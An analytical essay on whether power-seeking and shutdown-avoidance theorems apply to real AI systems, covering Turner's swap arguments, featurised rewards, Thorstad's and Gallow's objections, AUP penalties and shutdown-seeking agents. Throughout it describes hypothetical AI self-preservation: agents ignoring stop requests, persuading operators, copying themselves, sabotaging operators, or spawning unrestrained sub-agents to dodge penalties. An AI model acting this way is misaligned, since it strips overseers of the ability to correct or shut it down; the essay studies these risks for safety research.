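MONA limits what the training process optimises, which does not necessarily limit the trained agent's goals. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that language models trained to predict one token at a time can write coherent paragraphs, so short-sighted training can produce behaviour that is coherent over many steps. MONA removes the incentive for multi-step reward hacking, but a model that acquired long-term aims in another way, such as from a "character" its developers gave it, might still pursue them.

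Such a model could behave well throughout MONA training. If it cares about the distant future and the overseer approves of cooperative steps, cooperating may serve its aims just as well as it serves a short-sighted agent's. Training would then reward both equally, so the rewards would not directly distinguish them. The theorem about control incentives does not rule this out, because it describes an agent that maximises the reward for the current step.

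BoMAI avoids this difficulty because its objective is written into the algorithm. The planner's only goal is to maximize the total reward of one episode, so the remaining uncertainty is about its model of the world. The objective can be built in this way only because BoMAI is a mathematical ideal that nobody can run. If a practical version planned with a trained network, its designers would again have to find out how far ahead the network looked.

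## The assumption that any state can be given any reward

Line 3 of the swap proof exchanges the rewards of some states and treats the result, φR, as another goal the agent could have had. This works because a reward function in Turner and colleagues' model may assign any number to any state. Designers have much less freedom, because they reward things they can observe or calculate, such as points, items or users' ratings. A program that plays football might get a reward for each touchdown. Shuffling those rewards among all the possible arrangements of players and ball would usually produce a list with no pattern, in which one arrangement earns a reward and an almost identical one doesn't. The game has trillions of states, so nobody would write such a list.

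### Which goals the count includes

The plausible set is the set of reward functions that designers might actually specify. It is closed under reshuffling if every reshuffled version of a plausible reward function is also plausible. The touchdown example shows that real plausible sets are not closed under reshuffling.

The 2021 definition of "most" counts every member of an orbit, whereas Turner and Tadepalli count only the members in the plausible set Θ (the "orbit inside Θ"). Their result therefore concerns goals that an agent might really have, but it needs condition 2 of Definition 3.5, which requires the partners produced by the swaps to be in Θ too.

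Suppose that arrangements 1, 2 and 3 of the three-outcome example are the only ones that designers might specify. Shutdown is best in the first two and cherry in the third, so shutdown is now best in most of them, although the maze and the agent are the same as before. Of the four partners that the swaps produce, only arrangement 3 is one that designers might specify.

If designers might specify only arrangements 3 to 6, the plausible set is again not closed under reshuffling, but now survival is best in every plausible arrangement. The theorem still holds because condition 2 applies only to goals that favour shutdown, and the plausible set contains none.

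Adding a plausible goal can break this condition only if the goal favours shutdown, because its partners must then be plausible too. To show that the condition fails, a critic therefore has to find plausible goals that favour shutdown and whose partners are implausible. Pointing out that designers can't specify every reshuffled reward isn't enough.

### Rewards built from features

A featurised reward depends only on chosen features of a state. The simplest kind is a weighted sum,

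R(s) = α₁ × feat₁(s) + α₂ × feat₂(s) + …

where feat₁(s) might be the number of keys the player holds in state s, and α₁ the value of a key. The designers choose the weights, so the relevant orbit contains the ways of reshuffling the weights among the features. Four different weights can be arranged in only 24 ways, however many states the game has.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the change of orbit makes the result smaller but doesn't change its direction. Turner and Tadepalli prove that if every possible final screen can have its own reward, leaving the first room is optimal at least n times as often as staying, where n is the number of screens the player can reach only by leaving, divided by the number reachable without leaving, and rounded down. This n is very large because rooms, scores and inventories can combine in so many ways. When only the four kinds of item are rewarded, the ratio falls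 to the three to one described earlier.

Featurising can also make the result stronger. Alexander Turner's 2022 analysis of featurised rewards uses a small grid with these stopping places:

| First move | Where the agent can stop | Features (triangle, circle, star) |
|---|---|---|
| Left | A plain square | (0, 0, 0) |
| Left | A triangle | (1, 0, 0) |
| Right | A plain square | (0, 0, 0) |
| Right | A circle | (0, 1, 0) |
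| Right | A star | (0, 0, 1) |

The agent maximises its average reward, so only its stopping place matters. If each square can have its own reward, the right side contains one copy of the left side with one square left over. One copy guarantees that at least 1/2 of every orbit favours going right. (Counting the five stopping places directly gives at least 3/5, since each is equally likely to be the best.)

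Now suppose the reward depends only on the shape. The two plain squares have identical features, so they get the same reward whatever the weights are. Swapping the weights of the triangle and the circle gives one copy of the left side, and swapping those of the triangle and the star gives a second. With two copies, the guaranteed share rises to 2/3. This share includes ties, which occur, for example, when all three weights are negative and the agent prefers a plain square on either side.

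### When a swap of states is also a swap of weights

The shape features work because they fit the symmetry of the grid. Let φ exchange the triangle with the circle and the two plain squares with each other, and let ψ exchange the first two features. One can move from the triangle to the circle and then read off the features, which gives (0, 1, 0). One can also read off the triangle's features, (1, 0, 0), and then exchange the first two, which gives the same answer. Turner's sufficient condition is that the two orders always agree:

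feat(φ(s)) = ψ(feat(s)) for every state s

In mathematical terms, featurising and reshuffling commute. A short calculation explains why this repairs line 3 of the swap proof. Writing α · feat(s) for the weighted sum,

φR(s) = R(φ(s)) = α · feat(φ(s)) = α · ψ(feat(s)) = ψ(α) · feat(s)

The last step holds because swapping two entries in one list gives the same sum as swapping the corresponding two in the other. So φR is also a featurised reward, with weights ψ(α). If the designers could have chosen those weights, the swapped goal is plausible and the proof holds.

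The condition does not always hold. Suppose the features are the agent's coordinates, x and y, and the reward is ax + by. In one of Turner's grids, going up leads only to (0, 1), while going right lets the agent stop at (1, 0). Swapping a and b turns any reward that favours going up into one that favours going right, so at least half of each orbit favours going right.

In another of his grids, an agent that goes left can stop at (−1, 0) or (−1, −1), and one that goes right can stop at (1, 0) or (1, 1). The squares on the right are those on the left with the signs reversed, but swapping a and b never turns a negative coordinate into a positive one, so the theorem does not apply. The best square on the right is worth 2a + b more than the best one on the left. If the weights are −1 and −2, this difference is −4 or −5, depending on which weight goes with which coordinate, so the agent goes left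 in both cases, whereas with weights of 1 and 2 it goes right in both.

The results in these cases depend on the signs of the weights, which reshuffling cannot change. Real designers choose the signs deliberately, making a weight positive if they want more of something and negative if they want less.

### Weights for resources in two games

Turner applied this to two computer games, reasoning about what training would produce rather than running it. In StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources and fight, the imagined reward was a weighted sum of the resources the agent held at the end. In Minecraft, a building game, the reward depended on how much iron ore and coal was in chests within 100 blocks of the starting point after two in-game days.

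| Weights | StarCraft II | Minecraft |
|---|---|---|
| All zero | Training changes nothing, and the untrained agent soon loses | Training changes nothing, and the agent doesn't tend to gain power |
| All negative | The agent discards its resources, and may then lose the game without any loss of reward | The agent stores nothing in chests, and otherwise learns little |
| At least one positive | The agent gathers as much as it can of that resource, and so seeks power | The agent tends to stay alive, if the training is good enough |

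In the last row, Turner expects that no weights would make a well-trained agent simply die, so there are no partners to check. The conclusion comes mostly from thinking about the task rather than from the swap argument.

A commenter objected to the middle row. If the StarCraft agent began with a large stockpile, it might attack its opponent to prevent interference while it got rid of everything, or build factories to spend faster. Trying to lose at chess poses a similar problem, and early play in losing chess can look much like ordinary play. Turner replied that he had assumed a fixed opponent and the game's normal starting resources, where building a unit or two uses up the stockpile. He did not mean that negative weights are safe in general, and an agent rewarded for having less of something may still need power to get rid of it.

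In 2023, Turner added a warning to his analysis. He still thought its narrow claims were correct, but he called the analysis practically irrelevant to alignment because it treats the reward function as the trained agent's goal.

### The three-outcome example with features

In the three-outcome example, suppose the reward has one feature for "shut down" and one for "running". Cherry and apple both count as "running", so they have the same reward. If the weights are 10 and 5, shutdown is best when its feature has the 10, and survival is best when "running" has it. The count was originally two to one for survival, but now it is one to one. It would still be one to one with a thousand fruits, because they would all have the same reward.

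Other features give other counts. Suppose that the designers reward only fruit, so that shutdown is always worth 0:

| What the reward depends on | Weights | Arrangements that favour survival |
|---|---|---|
| The exact outcome | 10, 5 and 0 | 4 of 6 |
| Shut down or running | 10 and 5 | 1 of 2 |
| Which fruit the player gets | 10 and 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Which fruit the player gets | 10 and −5 | 2 of 2 |
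| Which fruit the player gets | −5 and −10 | 0 of 2 |

The third row is closest to ordinary practice. Designers usually reward progress on a task without thinking about shutdown. Such a reward has no reshuffled version that favours shutdown, because none of its weights applies to shutdown. Anyone who objects to the theorems on the grounds that real rewards are highly structured should therefore say what the structure is, since it can remove the tendency to survive or make it universal.

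Defining reward by features also supplies the premise missing from the reply to Thorstad's Dreamland, because every harmless state there has the same value if reward depends only on parcel deliveries. Dreamland's states would differ in value again if reward depended on what happened inside it.

### Goals about whole histories

A goal can also depend on how an outcome came about. Turner compared two ways of assigning utility to an episode. The first assigns a utility to each action-observation history, the full sequence of what the agent did and observed. The second assigns a utility to each observation history and ignores the actions.

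Suppose the player first goes left or right, then presses one of two buttons. If he goes left, he dies and the screen stays dark whichever button he presses. If he goes right, button A brings the cherry and button B brings the apple.

| Actions | What the player observes |
|---|---|
| Left, then A | Dark screen |
| Left, then B | Dark screen |
| Right, then A | Cherry |
| Right, then B | Apple |

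If histories include actions, there are four histories, two on each side of the tree. Four different utilities can be assigned to them in 24 ways, and each history is best in six, so going left and going right are each best in 12. Instrumental convergence therefore disappears for an optimal agent, even though one side of the tree represents death.

If only observations count, there are three histories: dark screen, cherry and apple. Going right is best in four of the six ways to assign them utilities of 10, 5 and 0, as in the original example.

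The difference again comes from closure. Take a goal that gives 10 to the cherry, 5 to the apple and 0 to the dark screen. When goals can depend on actions, swapping the utilities of the two histories on the right with those of the two on the left gives 10 to "left, then A" and 5 to "left, then B". When goals can depend only on observations, no goal can assign those values, because both histories show the same dark screen and must get the same utility. Some goals that favour survival therefore lose their partners. Goals that favour death keep theirs, since the dark screen's utility can still be swapped with the cherry's.

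The gap grows with the number of steps. In Turner's larger example, the agent watches a black-and-white image through a webcam for 50 steps and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips pixel 1 at the first step, it dies and its later actions have no effect. With a 100-by-100 image, only one sequence of images can follow death, but 10¹⁹⁶ can follow a first flip of pixel 2. For every utility function over observation histories, at least 10¹⁹⁶ out of every 10¹⁹⁶ + 1 reshuffled versions make flipping pixel 2 at least as good as flipping pixel 1.

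He also compared goals of different kinds in a version with only four pixels:

| What the utility can depend on | Histories or states after flipping pixel 1 | After flipping pixel 2 | Tendency to avoid death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and observations | About 3 × 10²⁹ | About 3 × 10²⁹ | None |
| Observations only | 1 | About 3 × 10²⁹ | Strong |
| The final state | 1 | 16, by Turner's count | Moderate, at least 16/17 |

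(If the agent must flip exactly one pixel at every step, it can reach only eight of the 16 final images, so the last share becomes 8/9, but the order of the three rows stays the same.) The theorems about reward functions on states belong in the last row. They are weaker than the result for observation histories because only the final state affects an average-reward agent's average.

A computer chess experiment by Beal and Smith gives some practical support to the contrast. They had a chess program assign random values to positions and play against copies that searched a different number of moves ahead. The copies that searched deeper consistently won. With random values, a program that looks only one move ahead makes a random move, much like an optimal agent with random preferences over its own actions. A program that searches further tends towards positions where it has more moves available,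 because more continuations give it more chances of finding a high value. Having many available moves also helps in real chess.

### What the result for action histories leaves open

A reader of Turner's analysis asked whether adding some record of actions to a realistic utility function would solve the problem. The reader correctly pointed out that many utility functions over action-observation histories ignore the actions, and that these would still have strong convergence. The goal "get the cherry" makes survival optimal whether or not the designers could also have written "get the cherry, but only after pressing A". Letting goals refer to actions adds many strange goals to the set, which balance the count, but it doesn't change the goals already there.

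The even split also assumes that the player keeps pressing buttons after dying. If shutdown stops the agent from acting, there is only one history on the left and two on the right, so survival is best in four of six arrangements even when actions count. With ten binary choices after survival and none after shutdown, there would be 1,024 histories for survival and one for shutdown. A machine that is off produces no actions, so a realistic model of shutdown often gives survival more histories again.

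### The dispute over agents that produce text

In an online discussion with Turner, a commenter imagined a chatbot that sells things, where the state is all the text that the customer and the chatbot have written. Each message leads to a new state, and no two conversations lead to the same one. If the text includes messages the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the browser window, the possible conversations form a tree with the same number of branches at every point. With independent random rewards, every state then has equal POWER.

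Turner agreed and said that this environment has no instrumental convergence. Nothing that happens to the customer changes how much text the chatbot can choose from, so most goals don't favour one string over another. He added that the tree would no longer be regular if someone could shut the chatbot down for writing strange things.

The commenter thought this conclusion must be wrong for a very capable chatbot. If its reward were the money a customer pays, it might find a message that tricks the customer into running a program that takes over other computers, records enormous payments and prevents anyone from interfering. Turner replied that this example describes one reward function, while convergence is a claim about most of them. He also objected that the commenter had switched from a model containing only text to one containing the physical world.

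The commenter then expanded the state to include the position of every atom in a world like ours, where the chatbot's text would appear. One can always add a log to such a world that records every action and affects nothing else. Different sequences of actions then never lead to the same state, so the possible futures again form a regular tree. The commenter argued that if adding a harmless log destroys instrumental convergence, something is wrong with the definition.

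Turner accepted that convergence disappears for most goals over the enlarged set of states, because most of those goals depend on what is in the log. But a goal carried over from the original world ignores the log, so the same actions remain optimal. He expected people to give AI systems goals with this structure, so he still expected convergence in practice.

The two-step tree can illustrate both positions. Adding a log of button presses makes "dead after A" and "dead after B" different states, so survival is best in 12 of 24 arrangements instead of four of six. But if the reward still depends only on what is on the screen, the count remains four of six. By this point in the discussion, the two nearly agreed about the mathematics but still disagreed about whether "convergence" should mean a tendency among all the goals that can be stated in a model or among the goals that an AI system is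 likely to have.

The second meaning is more useful for judging a real chatbot, and under it the commenter's example is serious. "Earn as much as possible from this customer" is a short, plausible goal, and it is about the world rather than the text. A chatbot that pursued it competently would have a reason to keep the conversation going and prevent anyone from ending it, since a closed conversation brings in no more money. The same reason applies to a chatbot whose goal is to collect signatures or get a program working. The chatbot can meet each of these goals only by producing text, but success depends on the text's effects.

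### Scoring what a language model writes

A language model's actions are the words it writes, so a score for its transcript can, in principle, depend on every action. If developers drew such scores at random, the best transcript would usually be gibberish, with no tendency towards survival or anything else. In practice, they often use a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. A rubric is a featurised reward, and its effect on shutdown depends on the criteria.

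Suppose someone asks an AI coding agent to stop. Its rubric has one criterion for complying with such requests, one for finishing the program and one for writing tests. The agent meets only the first if it stops, and only the other two if it ignores the request.

| Weights, in any order | Arrangements in which ignoring the request scores higher |
|---|---|
| 10, 5 and 0 | 4 of 6 |
| 10, 6 and 5 | 6 of 6 |

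In the second row, even a weight of 10 for compliance is less than the 11 points available for the other two criteria combined. Adding more criteria for good work makes this worse, because the agent can meet them only by carrying on. The developers can fix this by giving compliance more weight than everything else combined, say 12 against 6 and 5. They would never swap that 12 with the weight for writing tests, so the plausible set doesn't contain the partners that the proof needs.

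This works only if the rubric contains the criterion. An ordinary programming rubric would not mention shutdown, so any positive weights for finishing and testing would favour carrying on. A constitution, a written list of principles that a model uses to judge answers, can fill this gap with one principle about shutdown that applies to every task. But the judge must still notice when the principle is relevant. If the judge reads only the final answer, an agent that interfered with its off switch earlier would get the same score as one that didn't.

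### Rules about acts

A rule such as "never block the off switch" penalizes an act instead of assigning a value to an outcome. In the three-outcome example, suppose that going right at the fork carries a penalty of 6, which stays fixed when the utilities are reshuffled. A fruit worth 10 then yields only 4, which is better than a shutdown worth 0 but worse than one worth 5. Survival is therefore best in two of the six arrangements, and with a penalty of 11 it would be best in none.

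The rule penalizes only the acts it describes. If the designers forgot a side door to the junction, the agent can use it without a penalty, and survival is again best in four arrangements. Similarly, an agent with a rule against blocking its off switch might persuade the operator not to press it, or start a copy of itself elsewhere. Like restrictions on the environment, a list of forbidden acts tends to protect less as the agent becomes more capable.

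The designers could instead penalise the outcome they want to avoid, for example by subtracting points whenever a shutdown request fails. That covers the side door, the persuasion and the copy. However, it also gives the agent a reason to stop people from sending requests, since a request that is never sent can't fail. Rules about acts are easier for an agent to get round, but they give it less reason to manage what other people do.

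### Rewards for each step of the work

Process-based reward scores each step an agent takes in a task, such as each line of a mathematical proof, instead of only the result. It resembles a rule about acts, since a good step earns its score even if the final answer is wrong. The agent gains nothing from a bad step that leads to a good result, so it has one less reason to gain power as a means to that result.

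But scoring steps does not by itself remove the incentive to avoid shutdown. Suppose the agent maximises its total score, has ten steps left and expects to average 0.7 per step. Carrying on adds 7 to its expected total and stopping now adds 0, whatever the task is. A longer task would increase the gain from carrying on. The designers can avoid this by having the agent maximise only the score of its current step, as in MONA. They could also have it maximise its average score per completed step, so that it loses by stopping early only if the remaining steps would have raised the average.

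As with MONA's approval, the scores must also not depend on what the steps lead to. If developers score a step by whether the program ran or the customer paid, the reward again depends on what happens in the world, even if it is given step by step. The same happens when a language model gains tools. Its text becomes commands whose results it observes, and scoring those results gives it a reason to keep operating that scoring well-written sentences did not.

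## The step from most reward functions to likely ones

Counting only the goals that designers might specify still gives each of those goals equal weight. Turner and colleagues concede in a footnote that designers may be likelier to specify some members of an orbit than others. They write that, without further information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking wherever their conditions hold. But designers usually try to specify a good reward, so a forecast has to give some goals more weight than others.

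### Weighting the votes

Suppose there are n survival outcomes and one shutdown outcome, all with different utilities. Each outcome is best in an equal share of the arrangements, so n arrangements favour survival for every one that favours shutdown. Let w be how many times likelier designers are to build an agent with a given shutdown-favouring arrangement than with a given survival-favouring one. Then

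P(the agent favours survival) = n / (n + w)

In the three-outcome example, the four arrangements that favour survival have a total weight of 4, and the two that favour shutdown have a total weight of 2w. The probability of favouring survival is therefore 4/(4 + 2w), or 2/(2 + w). If the weights differ within each group, the formula still holds with w as the average shutdown weight divided by the average survival weight.

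| Survival outcomes | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 20 | w = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 50% | 9% | 0.0002% |
| 100 | 99% | 98% | 83% | 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 50% |

The theorems correspond to the column for w = 1. The probability of survival falls below one half only when w is greater than n, so in a world with a million survival outcomes, w would have to be above a million.

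Turner and colleagues asked in 2021 whether an environment with a million suitable swaps creates a stronger incentive than one with a single swap. Under Turner and Tadepalli's later rule about swaps that don't overlap, the incentive is stronger when measured by the count, but whether it is also stronger when measured by probability depends on how w changes as n grows.

### Helping or robbing a stranger

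Thorstad objects that we learn little about an agent by rearranging its goals, because it acts on the values it has. In his example, an agent in a small maze values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. It shuts itself down, no matter how many rearrangements of those numbers would have made it stay on.

On the most natural reading he finds, the rearrangements would matter because the agent could easily have ended up with one of them if its design or training environment had been slightly different. If so, developers who train many such agents should expect many of them to avoid shutdown.

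Thorstad doubts that an agent could so easily have had one of the other arrangements of values. He imagines meeting an old lady, and values helping her across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who thinks robbery mildly good and helping terrible. Different parents and a different upbringing would not easily have turned him into that person. He then adds the options of blackmail at −150 and murder at −500. Helping is now best in only six of the 24 ways to assign the four values, but he is hardly more likely to have become a criminal.

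In the formula, this claim means that w grows with n. If a person like Thorstad has a 99.9 per cent chance of preferring to help, however many crimes are available, then w is 999 when there is one crime and 2,997 when there are three.

The objection succeeds against the theorems taken alone. Thorstad points out that the model contains no learning process, so it cannot show which goals an agent might easily have had. In his 2024 paper, he calls this "designer neutrality": a theorem that ignores what designers do can show at most that they should exercise some judgement. Anyone who thinks choosing a good reward is hard has to argue for that separately.

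The example of the old lady doesn't show how hard it is, though. People inherit some sympathy for others and grow up among people who share it, which makes the swapped values unlikely. The dispute is over whether training gives an AI system anything as dependable.

### Whether w keeps pace with n

The best reply to Thorstad is that designers have little room for error. For an agent to accept shutdown when asked, its goal must rank shutdown above every survival outcome it can reach. If the designers mistakenly rank even one of those outcomes higher, the agent will pursue it instead, because an optimiser looks for the outcome with the highest value. Turner and colleagues say more briefly that even designers who try may struggle to specify a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

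Whether this reply works depends on how mistakes arise, which two simple models can illustrate. In the first, mistakes are all-or-nothing. The designers hit their target with probability p, and otherwise the agent gets an arrangement at random, so

P(survival) = (1 − p) × n / (n + 1)

In the second, each survival outcome has its own small chance q of ending up with a higher value than shutdown, independently of the others, so

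P(survival) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The table uses p = 0.9 and q = 1/10,000, and gives the w that each result implies.

| Survival outcomes | All-or-nothing mistakes | Implied w | Independent mistakes | Implied w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 28 | 0.02% | about 10,000 |
| 100 | 9.9% | 910 | 1% | about 9,950 |
| 10,000 | 10% | about 90,000 | 63% | about 5,800 |
| 1,000,000 | 10% | about 9,000,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 0 |

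When mistakes are all-or-nothing, w grows at the same rate as n, and a larger world is barely more dangerous than a small one. When mistakes are independent, w starts high and then falls, so even very careful designers fail once there are enough outcomes.

Thorstad's example fits the first model. One disposition, concern for other people, rules out robbery, blackmail and murder together, so adding a fourth crime gives him no new way to go wrong. A featurised reward behaves similarly. If a designer gives "running" too low a weight to compete with "shut down", that one decision affects every outcome in which the agent is running, however many there are. The relevant n is then closer to the number of separate ways to make a mistake than to the number of final states.

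The second model better fits outcomes that the designers never considered. A capable agent can bring about such outcomes, and the value it gives them depends on how its goal extends to unfamiliar cases. One correct judgement may not apply to all of them. So w probably grows as fast as n among familiar outcomes, but more slowly than n as the agent's options become stranger. Counting outcomes can't show where that change happens, and neither Thorstad nor Turner and colleagues measure it.

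### Drawing desires at random

In "Instrumental Divergence", Gallow makes no assumptions about designers and asks how much instrumental rationality implies by itself. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are unknown to us. He thinks it is a fair objection that training Sia for a task would make her more likely to want to perform it, but he sets the objection aside and draws her desires at random.

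A "world", in his model, is a way that everything might turn out, and a desire function gives each world a number. The draw meets three conditions:

1. The average value is the same for every world.
2. Values above and below that average are equally likely, at every distance from it.
3. The values of some worlds carry no information about the values of others.

Gallow mostly considers what he calls grand-world decisions, in which the description of a world includes which act Sia chose or that act's immediate effects. So two different acts never lead to the same world.

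He states in Proposition 3 that, given any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. With three or more acts, however, some can be more likely than others to be the best, which produces three biases.

**Leaving less to chance.** The expected utility of an act A is an average of the values of the worlds it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. Averaging over more worlds makes extreme results rarer. If the values follow a normal distribution with the same mean and spread for every world, the spread of A's expected utility is proportional to

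‖P_A‖ = √( Σ P_A(W)² )

where P_A(W) is the probability of world W given A. This quantity is 1 for an act with a certain result, about 0.71 for a coin toss between two worlds, and 0.1 for a lottery over a hundred equally likely ones. The wider the spread, the likelier an act is to be the best option, and also the worst. In Gallow's illustration, Sia chooses the three acts with probabilities of 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

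He also proves that, with m acts available, each has a probability of at least 1/2^(m−1) of being chosen. The bias is modest when there are few acts but can become large when there are many. In an extreme case, two acts have guaranteed outcomes, while a third is a lottery over so many worlds that its expected utility is always close to the average. The lottery is best only if both guaranteed outcomes are below average, which happens a quarter of the time, so each of the other acts is best three-eighths of the time. With ten guaranteed outcomes instead of two, the lottery is best once in 1,024 times, and each of the other acts about once in ten.

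**Keeping more choices for later.** Each day Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are five prizes and the result of every plan is certain, she waits on the first day with probability 4/5, because four of the five prizes come later. Gallow finds this bias toward waiting both in agents that commit to a plan at the start and in agents that predict their own later choices, though for different reasons. The three-outcome example has the same structure, so Sia survives there with probability 2/3, as in the original count.

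**Preserving desires.** Sia can keep her desires and later choose between a and b, or change them in a way that will make her choose a. There are three possible worlds: she keeps her desires and chooses a, keeps them and chooses b, or changes them and chooses a. She keeps her desires if she values either of the first two worlds more than the third. Gallow concludes only that this is more likely than not, but if her values for the three worlds come from the same distribution, the probability is exactly 2/3.

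### Why Gallow thinks the biases fall short

Nick Bostrom's list of convergent aims includes survival, self-improvement, better technology and more resources. Gallow finds no general bias towards any of these. Sia might leave more to chance by improving her own mind, since she would not know what she would choose afterwards. If she is a disruptive presence in the world, she might also leave more to chance by staying alive than by dying.

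A bias towards having more choices can even work against survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. With at most five rounds she has six plans, to stop after zero, one, two, three, four or five rounds, and five of the six begin with pulling the trigger. An agent equally likely to follow any plan would play with probability 5/6. (The bias against chance pulls the other way, and Gallow's example sets it aside by making the plans equally likely.)

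He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to pick either. Similarly, Sia might be somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening without being likely to do either. Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains "some grains of truth" but is mostly false, and that finding out what goals future systems will have requires empirical work.

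### Replies to Gallow

Proposition 3 is weaker evidence against convergence than it may appear, because it compares single acts or complete plans, while "survive" is a group of plans. In the three-outcome example, an agent with random desires prefers shutdown to the cherry half the time and to the apple half the time, but it prefers at least one of the fruits to shutdown two times in three. Similarly, if a thousand plans begin with earning money and one does not, and they all lead to different certain results, an agent with random desires will nearly always prefer to earn money first. Gallow would count this as an instance of his bias towards later choices. The remaining disagreement is over how often money, technology or survival opens up more outcomes, which no theorem about desires can settle.

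His third condition is also unrealistic, since an agent will usually value similar worlds similarly. Dropping it can weaken or strengthen convergence. If Sia values the two fruits almost identically, they count as one outcome and her chance of surviving falls towards one-half. But if her desires tend to be for more of something, whatever that is, resources would help with most of them.

Tarsney doesn't need this condition for his results, because his random draw lets the values of different outcomes depend on one another. His conclusion is still fairly close to Gallow's, since he thinks convergence may be of limited use for prediction.

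The grand-world assumption raises the same issue as goals over action histories, which let an agent care about its own acts and so even out the number of goals favoring each option. Gallow defends the assumption with the example of an agent that wants to calculate digits of π and might not want to take time off to seize resources. That is a sensible reason not to seize them, but the lost time also means fewer digits, so it would matter even under a goal about digits alone.

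*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward and Jen Semler with a third author, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Goal preservation is the aim that survived Gallow's analysis best. According to the paper, an agent is irrational if it neglects the means to a goal it has, but an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it by the time it stops pursuing it. This argument matters less for a system that, like Sia, ranks whole futures by its present desires, because such a system will tend to protect those desires whether or not rationality requires it.

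Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that AI systems may want power but question how much of it they would want. They point out that a country that seeks power need not wipe out every competitor, since it may also give modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. Their point applies to every version of the count, because a goal that narrowly favours survival counts the same as one that favours it whatever else is lost.

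### Penalising changes in what the agent could do

If the danger lies in typical rewards, designers can choose an untypical one on purpose. Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed a way of doing so in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). Their method, known as AUP, keeps the task reward R and subtracts a penalty for changing how well the agent could pursue other goals:

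R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ / scale) × Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

Each i is an auxiliary reward that the agent doesn't pursue. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most of that reward it could expect if it took action a now and acted optimally afterward, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the scale normalizes it. Because of the absolute value, the agent is penalized as much for gaining an ability as for losing one.

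The penalty is closely related to POWER, which averages attainable value over many goals. Here, the three-outcome example uses the six arrangements as the auxiliary rewards, a scale of 6, and a penalty that applies only at the fork. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, going right changes attainable utility by 5 in four arrangements and by 10 in two, for an average of 40/6, or about 6.7. If doing nothing takes the player to the junction instead, going left receives the same penalty. The table shows how many of the six task rewards favour survival.

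| λ | Doing nothing leads to shutdown | Doing nothing leads to the junction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 |

The 2020 paper tested AUP in five small gridworlds, including one where the agent would be switched off unless it disabled the switch first. AUP produced cautious but effective behaviour even when the auxiliary rewards were randomly generated and carried no information about what the designers wanted. Later that year, Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli applied it to SafeLife, a set of larger puzzles based on Conway's Game of Life, in which an agent must build or remove patterns without disturbing others. One random auxiliary reward was enough for the agent to complete its tasks and avoid many side effects, with a modest loss in performance. Both studies are now old, and neither involved a language model or an agent that could plan against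 its overseers.

AUP's main attraction is that its auxiliary rewards need very little precision, but "doing nothing" has to be defined much more carefully. At λ = 1, changing the default from shutdown to survival raises the count from two to six, because the penalty then protects the agent's existing power. An agent that is already running a factory might have to act to hand over control, and AUP would penalise the handover.

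The value of λ also matters, since the penalty changes nothing in the example when λ is 0.5. In 2020, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out that an agent could also get around the penalty by building a second agent to pursue the task without restraint, while keeping its own abilities close to the baseline. The penalty covers only what the first agent can do, so a more capable agent would have more ways to shift power to where the penalty doesn't apply.

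### Agents that want to be shut down

In *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose building agents whose only final goal is to be shut down. Developers would get useful work from such an agent by making shutdown the reward for finishing a task. Goldstein and Robinson think that reinforcement learning could produce such agents, and that the agents would lack some of the usual dangerous incentives. The goal also serves as a tripwire, because an agent that became able to escape its constraints would use that ability to shut itself down.

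This target is wide in one respect, because the designers need to get only the top of the ranking right. If shutdown is worth 10 and each fruit is worth 0, training could mistakenly give a fruit any value below 10 and the agent would still go left.

A reward for shutdown must specify exactly what counts as shutdown. Suppose the agent gets 1 for every step it is off, people will restart it after 100 steps, and ten steps of sabotage would make a restart impossible. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, accepting shutdown now is worth about 63, and sabotaging the operators first is worth about 90. If the agent instead gets a single reward the first time it is shut down, sabotage only delays that reward. The difference between "be shut down" and "stay shut down" is easy to miss when writing a reward, but it determines whether the agent has a reason to attack its operators.

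The agent may also look for a quicker route to its reward than the assigned task. If honest work leads to shutdown 60 per cent of the time and frightening the operators leads to it 90 per cent of the time, the agent does better by frightening them. Nate Soares and colleagues raised this problem in 2015, and Goldstein and Robinson argue that developers can overcome it. Switching off a misbehaving system at once removes its reason to do further damage, but it also teaches the system that misbehaviour works and leaves the task undone. So the proposal seems better suited to limiting harm from a dangerous system than to getting reliable work from it.

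### Learned human values

The most ambitious proposal is to have the agent learn what people value, so that it accepts shutdown when people would want it to. Thorstad argues that this does not require great precision, since a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. He names two kinds of error serious enough to cause catastrophe. In "catastrophic underweighting", the agent gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. In "rapid swamping", it values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs that harm.

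An agent will refrain from disempowering people as long as the disvalue it places on doing so, H, is greater than what it could gain for its other goals, G. If H should be 1,000 and G can never exceed 10, the developers could make H too small by a factor of 99 and the agent would still refrain. But if every factory it seizes adds 1 to G, then G exceeds even a perfectly specified H at the 1,001st factory. And if the agent never learned to care about the harm, any gain is enough. The developers therefore need to include the value and limit what can compete with it, both of which matter much more than setting the weights precisely.

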